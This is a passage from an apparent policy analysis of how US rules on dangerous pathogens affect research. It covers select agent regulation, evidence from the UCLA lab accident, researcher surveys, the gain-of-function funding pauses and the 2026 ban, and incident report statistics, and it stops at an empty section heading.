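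Publications on anthrax vaccines have declined since 2013, soon after the Tier 1 requirements were introduced. The timing suggests a link but does not establish one. The count is worldwide, 39 percent of the articles had no American contribution, and much vaccine research uses a purified protein that requires no live anthrax. The end of the funding boom could explain the decline equally well. Anthrax researchers in France work under strict permit rules, and *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* calls for a long-term evaluation of how such rules have affected research.

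### A natural experiment in chemistry

A better-designed study of safety rules comes from chemistry. On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was handling a chemical that ignites in air when it caught fire. She was not wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. State investigators concluded that she had not received adequate training. Prosecutors later charged the university's governing board and the professor who ran the laboratory, in the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) puts the cost to the University of California at more than $24.5 million.

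UCLA tightened its safety rules. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and inspections, some of them unannounced, rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. Laboratories had to write out their procedures for hundreds of hazardous substances. A legal settlement in July 2012 committed all University of California campuses to stricter practices.

Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, used these events to test whether safety rules reduce scientific output. They tracked the publications of 592 chemistry laboratories across the University of California from 2004 to 2017. Doctoral students in chemistry sorted these into "wet" laboratories, which do experiments with chemical and biological substances, and "dry" ones, which work by theory and computation, so the new rules had little effect on them. The researchers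 compared how output changed after 2008 in the two groups. If, for example, dry laboratories published 10 percent more than before and wet ones 7 percent more, the estimated effect of the rules would be a loss of about 3 percent. This method removes any trend that the two groups share. Output in the two groups had followed similar trends before the accident, so the dry laboratories are a credible guide to how the wet ones would have done without the new rules.

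The estimated loss was in fact about 3 percent of yearly publications, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Galasso and colleagues interpret it with a simple model in which the head of a laboratory divides effort between research, *r*, and safety, *s*. The best choice of research effort is

r = 1 − ρs

where ρ measures how safety work affects the cost of doing research. If ρ is positive, time spent on forms and training comes out of experiments. If ρ is negative, safety work pays for itself, perhaps because accidents interrupt research less often or because good students prefer a safe laboratory. Safety requirements rose steeply, so a small change in output implies that ρ is close to zero.

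The accident led a small number of laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals intensively before 2008 to cut back, mainly on flammable compounds and on hazardous ones that were new to them. Their overall research agenda did not appear to change, though their more hazardous projects stayed closer to their earlier work. Avoiding unfamiliar hazards may make a laboratory safer but also a little less adventurous, and a count of papers would not show the difference.

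This result is only a partial guide to pathogen rules. Chemists could often replace a dangerous compound and keep their research question, but someone who studies how plague kills cannot easily replace plague. The University of California also reduced the burden by paying for protective equipment and building digital tools for training and records. Its chemists did not have to wait for an FBI check or federal approval of a new experiment, or protect their materials from thieves. Galasso and colleagues note that biological materials are regulated more strictly than chemicals. Some campuses also tightened their rules years after UCLA did, which would make the average effect look smaller.

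The study suggests that more training, inspections and written procedures need not reduce output much. If the select agent rules reduce output considerably more, the cause may be requirements that the chemists did not face, such as clearances, prior approvals, secure buildings and limits on shipping materials. Testimony from pathogen researchers is consistent with this explanation.

The chemistry results also show that complaints can be accurate even when the average effect is small. Galasso and colleagues cite a survey of about 2,400 scientists by *Nature* and UCLA, in which one-fifth said safety rules had harmed their productivity. If each of those people had lost 15 percent of their output and nobody else had lost any, the average loss would be 3 percent.

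### What researchers told the surveys

Most of the evidence on how scientists experience the select agent rules comes from three surveys between 2004 and 2008. Morse summarizes the first two. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, surveyed select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005. Just over 20 percent said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad, and about 40 percent said they had used research money to pay for required security upgrades. This spending supports part of Dias and colleagues' explanation for the rising cost of papers, because grant money spent on cameras counts as research funding but produces no paper. In 2006 the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, heard complaints mainly about the time and cost of security measures, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples and barriers to international work.

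The third survey was by Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University who directed a center on biodefense law. In 2007 and 2008 she emailed questions to 509 lead investigators with funding for biodefense research, and 198 replied. Sutton (2009), in *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, reported that 93.4 percent of respondents thought select agents should be regulated. This is strong evidence that these scientists did not simply want to be left alone, though the question was about regulation in principle and not the rules they had. The low response rate weakens this evidence somewhat, since 61 percent of the people she contacted did not answer and the 185 or so who favored regulation were 36 percent of the total.

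Of the respondents, 88.4 percent wanted more specific requirements for biosafety training, and 41 percent preferred clear regulation to the advisory biosafety manual. Almost a quarter said that the inventory requirement was not useful at all, which agrees with the National Research Council committee's criticism of vial counts. Casman's interviewees also raised inventories, and she gives the example of having to record precise volumes when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Morse writes that Sutton's respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. However, only 16.7 percent ranked a background investigation first among ten components, so it may have led the list with far less than majority support.

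Sutton's main conclusion was that many scientists feared the regulations more than the pathogens. On a scale from 1 to 5, 64 percent of respondents rated their worry about accidentally violating the regulations and damaging their careers at 3 or higher, while 84 percent rated their worry about injury or death at work at 3 or lower. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it treats the middle score as high in one question and low in the other. Low concern about injury may also reflect justified confidence in the equipment and training. Fifty-nine percent said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions, and Sutton's center set one up in 2008.

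Sutton has since argued that this anxiety makes research less safe. In Social Science Space's *Scared Straight* (2016), she described researchers who worried so much about accidental violations that they could not concentrate on working safely. Her survey measured worry, not accidents, so it can't show that more anxious laboratories had worse safety records. Her argument is plausible, though, since people who fear punishment may hide mistakes and distracted people may make more of them.

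All three surveys reached people who were still working under the rules. Researchers who had destroyed their samples or changed fields were unlikely to appear on a list of funded biodefense investigators, and they were probably less happy with the system than those who stayed. The National Research Council describes Sutton's sample as investigators from the NIH's regional biodefense centers, who had benefited from the new funding. Morse suggests that scientists who entered the field after the rules took effect may also have accepted them more readily than those who had worked without them. If so, satisfaction would rise as the older generation retired, even if the rules stayed equally burdensome. The surveys may also be biased in the other direction, because people with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire.

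The surveys also all predate the Tier 1 requirements of 2012. Berger and colleagues made the same criticism in 2018 and added that most earlier studies did not separate the effects of the rules from those of changes in funding and publishing standards.

### Waiting for clearance

The delay scientists mention most often is the time it takes to bring a new person into the laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, told Grant that in 1998 she got clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory in about a month. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory and begin training for BSL-4.

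The select agent rules are responsible for only part of that wait. Berger and colleagues were told that the FBI check takes from one to a few months for American citizens and can take much longer for foreigners. Shurtleff and colleagues, who worked in or alongside BSL-4 laboratories at the Army's institute, the NIH and a research institute in Texas, describe background investigations of 3 to 24 months. The length depends on the type of clearance, and the most thorough investigation is for a Top Secret clearance, which only some government institutions require. Medical and behavioral screening can add one or two months. Newcomers then go through training, which often requires experience at level 3 and includes many hours in a pressurized suit with a mentor supervising. Much of this would be necessary for safety under any law. Shurtleff and colleagues were describing their own working conditions,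 and one of them worked in the Army institute's select agent office, so their account is expert testimony and not a measurement of lost output.

Delays matter partly because grants run on fixed schedules. A person without approval needs a constant escort in areas with access to select agents, so a new postdoctoral researcher may draw a salary for months while contributing little. Some laboratories told Berger and colleagues that they had stopped hiring foreigners for this reason. Many institutions had also cut back or ended visiting scientist programs, since most hosts require visitors to join the host's security program even if they already belong to one at home. The field therefore loses some of the training and informal exchange that visits provide.

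Direct spending on screening is small compared with biodefense research funding, and the checks probably cost less than the months of waiting. Berger and colleagues report that checking and assessing one person for Tier 1 work can cost more than $2,000. If all 8,902 people who had access to select agents in 2024 needed that assessment, the total at $2,000 each would be about $18 million, less than 2 percent of the new money that biodefense research received each year after the anthrax letters.

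Foreign governments also caused delays. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from a German institute. The sample came from an American soldier who was infected in Afghanistan and died of Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever. Hensley said that other countries had adopted strict laws resembling the American ones and that their scientists had become hesitant to share virus stocks. Loosening only the American rules would therefore not restore the earlier sharing of samples. She did not call for abolishing the regulations, which she described as "the price of doing business."

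### Research that stopped or moved

The first warnings that research could stop came before the rules were fully in force. In October 2003 the American Society for Microbiology asked the government to postpone the November deadline for full compliance because officials could not vet researchers and inspect laboratories in time, Perkel reported in *'Select agent' clearances delayed*. Provisional certificates issued that November eased the problem, but university administrators continued to complain. In The Scientist's *Researchers bemoan bioterror bureaucracy*, an associate dean at the University of Wisconsin–Madison called the flow of paperwork a roadblock to science and public health.

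John Galgiani, who directed a University of Arizona center on valley fever, wanted to know why the lung disease had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. It affects about 50,000 people a year. The fungus that causes it, *Coccidioides*, was then a select agent, and Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* that the clearance process had halted Galgiani's research. The rules applied to the fungus for about nine years, until it was removed from the list in 2012, even though it was present in the region's soil. To address this kind of mistake, *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 proposal, sets out priority experiments and thresholds that would show when an agent could safely move to a lower tier or leave the list.

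By contrast, Berger and colleagues found that many researchers shut down their SARS coronavirus programs when the virus joined the list in 2012 and turned to pathogens outside the rules. One of them had worked with another select agent before and knew the paperwork. Commenters had predicted these departures and were at least partly right, but no one has published a count of those who left, and some might have moved on anyway. Any expertise lost this way would have been valuable when COVID-19 arrived, though it is unknown how much was lost.

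Several universities told Berger and colleagues that they had recently hired few or no scientists to work on select agents but had continued to hire people who studied tuberculosis and other BSL-3 organisms not covered by the rules. Because the two kinds of work need similar laboratories, this suggests that the select agent rules caused the difference in hiring. The end of the biodefense boom could also explain it, since that would have reduced funding for select agent research without affecting tuberculosis research.

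Some of the most expensive requirements came from how institutions responded to vague rules. After military laboratories were found to have mistakenly shipped live anthrax, a 2017 amendment required each institution to validate its own procedures for killing pathogens before reusing the material. The amendment did not explicitly require laboratories to repeat earlier tests, but they had to do so to produce the records inspectors wanted. This cost from about $100,000 for two pathogens to several million dollars for institutions with many. Because it was laboratory work, the money came from research budgets instead of the overhead funds that usually cover compliance. Local safety committees did not know what standard inspectors would accept, and nearly a year later several virus laboratories still had no approved procedure, so they could not take treated samples out of high containment for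 further study.

These costs fell unevenly. Laboratories with Defense Department funding already had strict security and spent little to meet the Tier 1 standard. Drug companies often hired contract laboratories to do their select agent work, and the contractors passed the cost on to the government through higher fees. Public health and veterinary laboratories had more trouble. The average veterinary diagnostic laboratory was about 40 years old, used the same rooms for many kinds of test and paid for most of its own buildings. Several gave up their registration or Tier 1 status, and some stopped testing for select agents. Such testing helps detect outbreaks early, so in these cases the rules may have reduced the security they were meant to provide.

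Berger and colleagues interviewed people at institutions that had ended their select agent programs and at laboratories that had decided not to register, which corrects part of the bias in the earlier surveys. However, they spoke to a limited number of people, used the cases to illustrate the problems and did not estimate how common each one was. The interviewees also described only the costs of the rules, as the project intended. The study is good evidence that these effects occurred, but it can't show how much research the country lost.

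### The destroyed collections

Some losses may have been permanent. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register under the new rules. A collection gathered over decades from sick animals, patients and soil can preserve strains that no longer exist elsewhere, which researchers use to trace outbreaks and see how a pathogen has changed.

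The law gave curators a reason to be cautious, because keeping a forgotten vial could lead to prosecution, while destroying even a valuable strain carried no penalty. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he faced prison and large fines and was left with a record that could hurt his chances of a military career.

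Morse, who worked at CDC, disputes how much of the loss the rules caused. He says the Select Agent Program worked hard to find new homes for collections that institutions no longer wanted. He adds that many collections had no secure funding before the rules, and that some might have disappeared anyway or become too expensive to maintain under the new requirements. He agrees that better data are needed. A survey of curators in 2002 could have supplied them. The program's records cannot be used to count the lost collections, because laboratories that destroyed their cultures before the deadline never had to register.

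## Pauses and bans on funding for enhanced pathogens

Under the select agent rules, the federal government controls who may hold dangerous pathogens. Since 2014 it has also limited which experiments on them it will fund. These limits concern gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, most such work involves no infectious microbes. The dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment.

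The government has issued five policies on enhanced-pathogen research since 2014, and each is a rough natural experiment. Nobody appears to have measured any policy's effect on accidents or scientific output. The available records can mainly be used to compare how much research fell under each policy and how long scientists waited.

| Policy | Work covered | Who decides | Projects known to be affected | Wait |
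|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Experiments likely to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | Funding agencies | Poorly documented | Up to three years |
| Review framework, 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A review group in HHS | Four referred by July 2025 | Unclear |
| Unified policy, May 2024 | A wider range of enhanced agents and toxins | Institutions and agencies | None known; withdrawn within a year | None |
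| Executive order, May 2025 | Seven outcomes, any infectious agent or toxin | NIH | More than 40 suspended, 172 more flagged | At least 16 months |
| Ban, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, any biological agent | One independent board | No reviews reported yet | Target of 90 days |

### The 2014 pause

In 2012 two groups made headlines by enabling H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets through the air. A year-long halt to H5N1 research followed (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The U.S. government began its own pause on October 17, 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories.

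*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the terms of the funding pause. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route. It applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not take a blocked proposal to another department, although only HHS had funded the projects under discussion. An agency head could waive the pause for work that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took just over three years.

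The scope was narrow, but officials still had to predict the results of experiments. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such judgment in mid-2016. An ad hoc committee of NIH scientists debated whether a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and its account is one reading of the emails. But any rule that depends on what scientists "reasonably anticipate" will leave room for such decisions.

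A study of the pause's effect on output could compare papers on the three groups of viruses the pause covered with papers on other respiratory viruses. Any effect would probably be hard to detect, because most influenza research does not try to enhance the virus and could continue, and waivers exempted some of the paused work.

### Four reviews in seven years

In 2017 HHS replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The new framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that have been made more transmissible or virulent and could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The funding agency screened proposals and referred any that fitted the definition to a group drawn from across the department, which applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the researchers could respond to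 an accident. Unlike the pause, the framework allowed the government to fund work that enhanced a dangerous virus if reviewers found it justified.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (February 2026) reports that NIH referred only four projects to HHS for review from 2018 to July 2025. HHS found three acceptable after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the HHS review group recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but it found no safer way to answer the same scientific question.

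Four referrals in more than seven years could mean that hardly anyone proposes such work, that the screeners read the definition narrowly, or that researchers dropped the risky part before it reached the department. At NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a committee told applicants that they could go to department review, remove the experiments in question or submit a new proposal. Anyone who chose either of the last two options would not be counted among the four. The framework may therefore have changed much more research than the published count suggests, but no one can tell how much without the committee's records.

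GAO's main criticism concerns those records. HHS agencies already report the outcomes of some risk reviews, and the precautions that researchers took, to the White House, but do not publish them. NIH told GAO that in each year from late 2017 to mid-2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects with the pathogens and toxins covered by separate rules on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. These figures are not counts of gain-of-function projects, and they cannot be added up across years because many projects last for several. But they are the closest NIH has come to giving a denominator.

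Officials at CDC and HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) supported publishing more information, including the number of projects that reviewers turned down because of risk. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because no rule required it. They also said they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. The agency's reviews may still have made projects safer, because its committees withhold approval until researchers have fixed any problems, and a count of refusals would miss those changes.

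GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO examined the agencies' written procedures but did not test whether staff followed them, so its finding that the procedures match federal biosafety guidance gives little information about how well the reviews worked.

Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose this small sample to include opposing views, so the split does not measure opinion in the field. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from such research. One expert believed that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another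 thought a laboratory accident was one possible explanation. Without confirmed incidents, a before-and-after count of accidents cannot show whether a funding restriction worked.

### How a broad order caught tuberculosis research

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy that combined the framework with the dual-use rules, and gave agencies a year to put it into practice. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the office to revise or replace the policy. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The policy therefore produced no results to study. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, argued that its removal left researchers and biosafety staff in a "policy vacuum".

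The order followed years of argument over whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, a possibility that a House subcommittee raised in a December 2024 report. The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this research by seven experimental outcomes, such as drug resistance or greater transmissibility, and by the possibility of significant consequences for society.

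According to *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, the outcomes came from the earlier dual-use policies. The 2014 version of those policies applied them to only 15 listed agents and toxins, while the order applied them to any infectious agent or toxin. Without the list to limit which research was covered, university review committees had to rely on the test of societal consequences, which was new to them.

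NIH (2025) told grant holders in June that it would accept no requests for exceptions and gave them until the end of the month to check their work for projects that met the definition. It ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

By mid-July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist and research organization that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, about half. The tuberculosis count is the group's own, but the total number of suspended awards comes from reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

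Tuberculosis bacteria are dangerous, but they are already widespread. Treatment Action Group reports that the disease kills 1.3 million people a year. Twelve of the 22 awards were flagged under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Research on drug resistance almost has to involve resistant bacteria, so wording that covers any work conferring resistance will tend to include studies meant to overcome it. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research and had an interest in the result, but its description fits NIH's account of how the list grew.

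That account appeared on X, and OncoDaily reprinted it in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH had asked NIAID to identify every project that could fall under the definition. The staff did so, but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones actually met it, and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new policy. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe.

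Both sides agree that experts had cleared some of the suspended projects, but they disagree about whether that judgment should have come before or after the pause. NIH's position has some logic, since NIAID would have been clearing grants it had chosen to fund. Pausing everything first also does little harm if the final decisions come quickly, but they did not. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, or by early September 2025. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and the projects were still paused then.

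Broad wording can flag many harmless projects. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 projects, of which five are truly dangerous, and its definition catches all five along with 4 percent of the others. About 40 of the 45 flagged projects will be harmless. Narrower wording would reduce the false alarms but might miss some of the five. The 2017 framework led to four referrals in more than seven years, whereas the 2025 order led NIH to suspend or flag more than 210 awards in about two months. These counts are not strictly comparable because flagged awards have not yet had a full review. Nobody knows how many truly dangerous projects either screen caught or missed.

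The 2025 suspensions would make a better natural experiment than the 2014 pause. NIH used the same definition to list the suspended awards and the 172 flagged awards, so if many of the flagged awards continued, researchers could compare the two groups' publications and staffing. They would need NIH to release both lists and explain why it suspended some awards first.

### The 2026 ban

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which officials released on July 28, turned the pause into a permanent prohibition. No federal agency may fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society:

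1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that make up natural life;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. altering which species or tissues it infects;
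6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The policy describes this as a shift from a list of agents to a "risk-based approach". Its definition of a biological agent, taken from criminal law, covers any microorganism that can cause disease or harm in any living thing, or that can spoil food, water or equipment, which would include common bread mold. The fifth outcome is also broad, since "altering" a virus's host range could mean narrowing it. Almost all the limits on the policy's scope therefore come from the phrase about consequences for society, which the policy defines through examples such as a surge of hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

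A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts consider reasonably likely to lead to one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund this work only after a review, which begins with the lead scientist.

The scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a review committee of at least five people at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the work, the scientist and committee then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to a single independent body that reviews proposals for the whole government. Its members come from fields including microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and have no conflicts of interest. It should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days in an emergency or for critical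 national security work. If funded research unexpectedly starts to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The HHS group could recommend funding for an enhanced pathogen if the benefits were large enough, but the review body that replaces it must confirm that a project is not in the banned category. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the development of vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so benefits may still affect whether a project meets the definition of that category. The text is also inconsistent, because one table allows potential dangerous research after review, while the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for allowing such research.

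A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The penalty can apply even when someone fails to recognize that a project has become dangerous. The review body may also audit, each year, up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless.

These penalties give institutions a strong reason to flag too many projects. For example, a university that receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding would lose $500 million if it were cut off for five years. If sending one project for review costs $100,000 in staff time and delay, the university would gain on average by flagging any project with more than a one in 5,000 chance of bringing the maximum penalty. Agencies probably wouldn't impose that penalty for an honest mistake, which would make the real threshold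 higher. Individual scientists have the opposite incentive, since declaring a project can delay or end it. The audits are presumably meant to counter this.

The ban also covers life-science research in countries of concern, or by foreign people and institutions of concern. It excludes purely computational work unless one of these is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, under the same policy, the White House science office will convene a group to follow developments involving both biology and artificial intelligence.

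### What supporters and critics say

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov. Supporters have also argued that one rule is better than several, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single, clear standard. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had welcomed the 2025 suspensions, has long wanted an independent agency to review risky projects before any department funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. The new review body partly meets that goal, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would address part of GAO's criticism.

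The weakest of these claims is that the standard is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Experience under the 2025 order, which used similar criteria, supports their concern. According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, both NIH-funded researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly had trouble applying those criteria uniformly. To predict what a change to a microbe will do, a reviewer needs detailed knowledge of how that microbe causes disease.

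ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, has objected to both policies. In July 2025 it led a letter arguing that the suspended projects had already passed strict safety review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would prefer the government to invest in facilities and training. By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. This only partly answers the objection, because much of the suspended tuberculosis work was basic research that might lead to a drug years later.

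Both sides are arguing about a policy that agencies had not yet put into practice. Agencies had until October 18, 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until November 17 (120 days) to issue instructions to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows until January 16, 2027 (180 days) for the instructions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, listed the NIH instructions as still to come, and NIH does not appear to have issued them by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both the instructions and the review body exist. The tuberculosis researchers' pause, which NIH called temporary, had lasted at least 16 months.

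### Why private work escapes

All five policies work through federal funding. An agency can attach conditions to its own grants but needs a law from Congress to forbid experiments that others fund. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States will require "additional statutory action". The policy leaves privately funded work to an interagency group.

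The policy reaches some private work indirectly. A university that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the definitions and report each year any privately funded project that meets them. It is "strongly encouraged" to prevent dangerous work, but the ban covers only federal funding. A company with no federal funding has no duty to report. It is encouraged to adopt similar checks, and failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds or contracts.

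The select agent rules apply to private laboratories, but only those that hold listed agents. The rules require federal approval for certain experiments, such as giving a listed pathogen drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control.

Bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would not have closed this gap. One would bar federal research grants to institutions that carry out certain gain-of-function experiments, and two others would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research. The first could put pressure on universities over privately funded projects, but none would apply to a company that takes no federal money.

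Funding limits may also push research elsewhere. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) point out in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* that American restrictions cannot bind other countries and may give rival states an opening to advance. It is unknown whether projects moved abroad or to private sponsors after 2014 or 2025, and this would be hard to find out because no federal body tracks privately funded work across the country. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal entity assess the combined risk of the nation's high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By December 2025 the government had not acted on that recommendation.

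## What incident reports count

Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases of select agents to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. CDC received 16 reports in total in 2004. The rise is poor evidence that the work became more dangerous, because 70 percent of the 2024 releases happened in hospital and diagnostic laboratories that are not registered to hold select agents. Staff there usually learned only later that a sample contained one. Registered laboratories reported slightly fewer releases in 2024 than in 2009.

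### From accident to statistic

*Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a review by the HHS inspector general, describes how institutions report incidents. The institution's Responsible Official must contact the program within 24 hours. The first message gives the agent, the amount, the place and the time. For a release, it also gives the number of people who may have been exposed and the institution's response. The institution must also report a theft or loss to the police. The full form, due within seven days, should include evidence such as entry logs. An institution that is unsure whether anything escaped should report anyway.

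CDC staff then decide whether a reportable event took place, what type it was and how much risk it posed to the public. If they find that nothing reportable happened, they send the institution a letter and close the file. Otherwise they look for the causes, sometimes visit the institution, and send it a list of things to fix. The file stays open until they are satisfied with the reply.

One accident can therefore appear in several different counts, and the government has changed which one it uses. In its report to Congress on 2009, a "confirmed" release of a human pathogen meant one that had made a worker ill. By that test, the government confirmed one of the year's 196 reported releases. The report on 2014 instead counted every event that met the legal definition of a release, and 168 of 185 did. The government also changed how it counted losses. In 2012 it confirmed none of nine reported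 losses, mostly because investigators had traced them to bad records. In 2014 it counted all ten as losses, although investigators had explained every one. Differences between these figures across years would mostly reflect the change in definitions.

### The count since 2003

Henkel, Miller and Weyant, three CDC officials, published the first full account of the reports in *Applied Biosafety* in 2012. They counted 727 reports to CDC from 2004 to 2010, of which 639 were of releases, 88 of losses and none of thefts. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), the yearly number rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010.

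CDC (2017) released the government's reports to Congress in response to a freedom-of-information request. They continue the series to 2015 and add incident reports made to the Department of Agriculture. The table combines their figures with those for 2024. The split between registered and unregistered laboratories is approximate for 2009, 2010 and 2014.

| | All reports | Losses | Releases | Releases, registered | Releases, unregistered |
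|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 83 | 28 | 46 | | |
| 2007 | 71 | 9 | 58 | | |
| 2008 | 116 | 13 | 103 | | |
| 2009 | 243 | 17 | 196 | 94 | 102 |
| 2010 | 275 | 25 | 250 | 97 | 153 |
| 2011 | 247 | 12 | 235 | 111 | 124 |
| 2012 | 247 | 9 | 238 | 110 | 128 |
| 2013 | 219 | 20 | 199 | 107 | 92 |
| 2014 | 195 | 10 | 185 | 93 | 92 |
| 2015 | 245 | 12 | 233 | 122 | 111 |
| 2024 | 282 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 |

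In a proposed rule in the Federal Register in January 2024, CDC estimated from data for about 2021 that the program received 185 reports a year. If that is right, the number of reports fell by a quarter after 2015 and then rose by about half by 2024.

The published totals rose 109 percent from 2008 to 2009, partly because of a change in counting. The 2008 total leaves out 38 forms that did not describe a reportable event, while the 2009 total includes 30 such forms. With those forms counted in both years, reports rose 58 percent, from 154 to 243.

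Most losses are clerical errors. Of the 28 possible losses before 2007, 10 were miscounted vials and 12 were shipments sent out incomplete. Three involved missing infected mice. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had sterilized them along with the bedding. In one of the nine cases in 2024, the institution recovered the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors.

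A few losses were real. In 2013 one institution lost a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever, and the FBI found no criminal intent. The same year, a patient's bacterial sample disappeared on its way to a laboratory for tularemia testing. Tularemia is caused by a Tier 1 agent, and a second sample from the same source tested positive. This loss does not seem to be in Shelby and colleagues' count of one lost package in 4,402 transfers, presumably because that count covered approved transfers and the sender, not having identified the pathogen, had not sought approval.

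The reports to Congress record no confirmed theft from 2003 to 2015, and laboratories reported none in 2024. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a theft is counted only if someone notices it. When a vial is missing, investigators rely partly on the laboratory's own records to decide whether the cause was a clerical error, and an insider who took the vial might have written some of those records.

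### Who filed the 2024 reports

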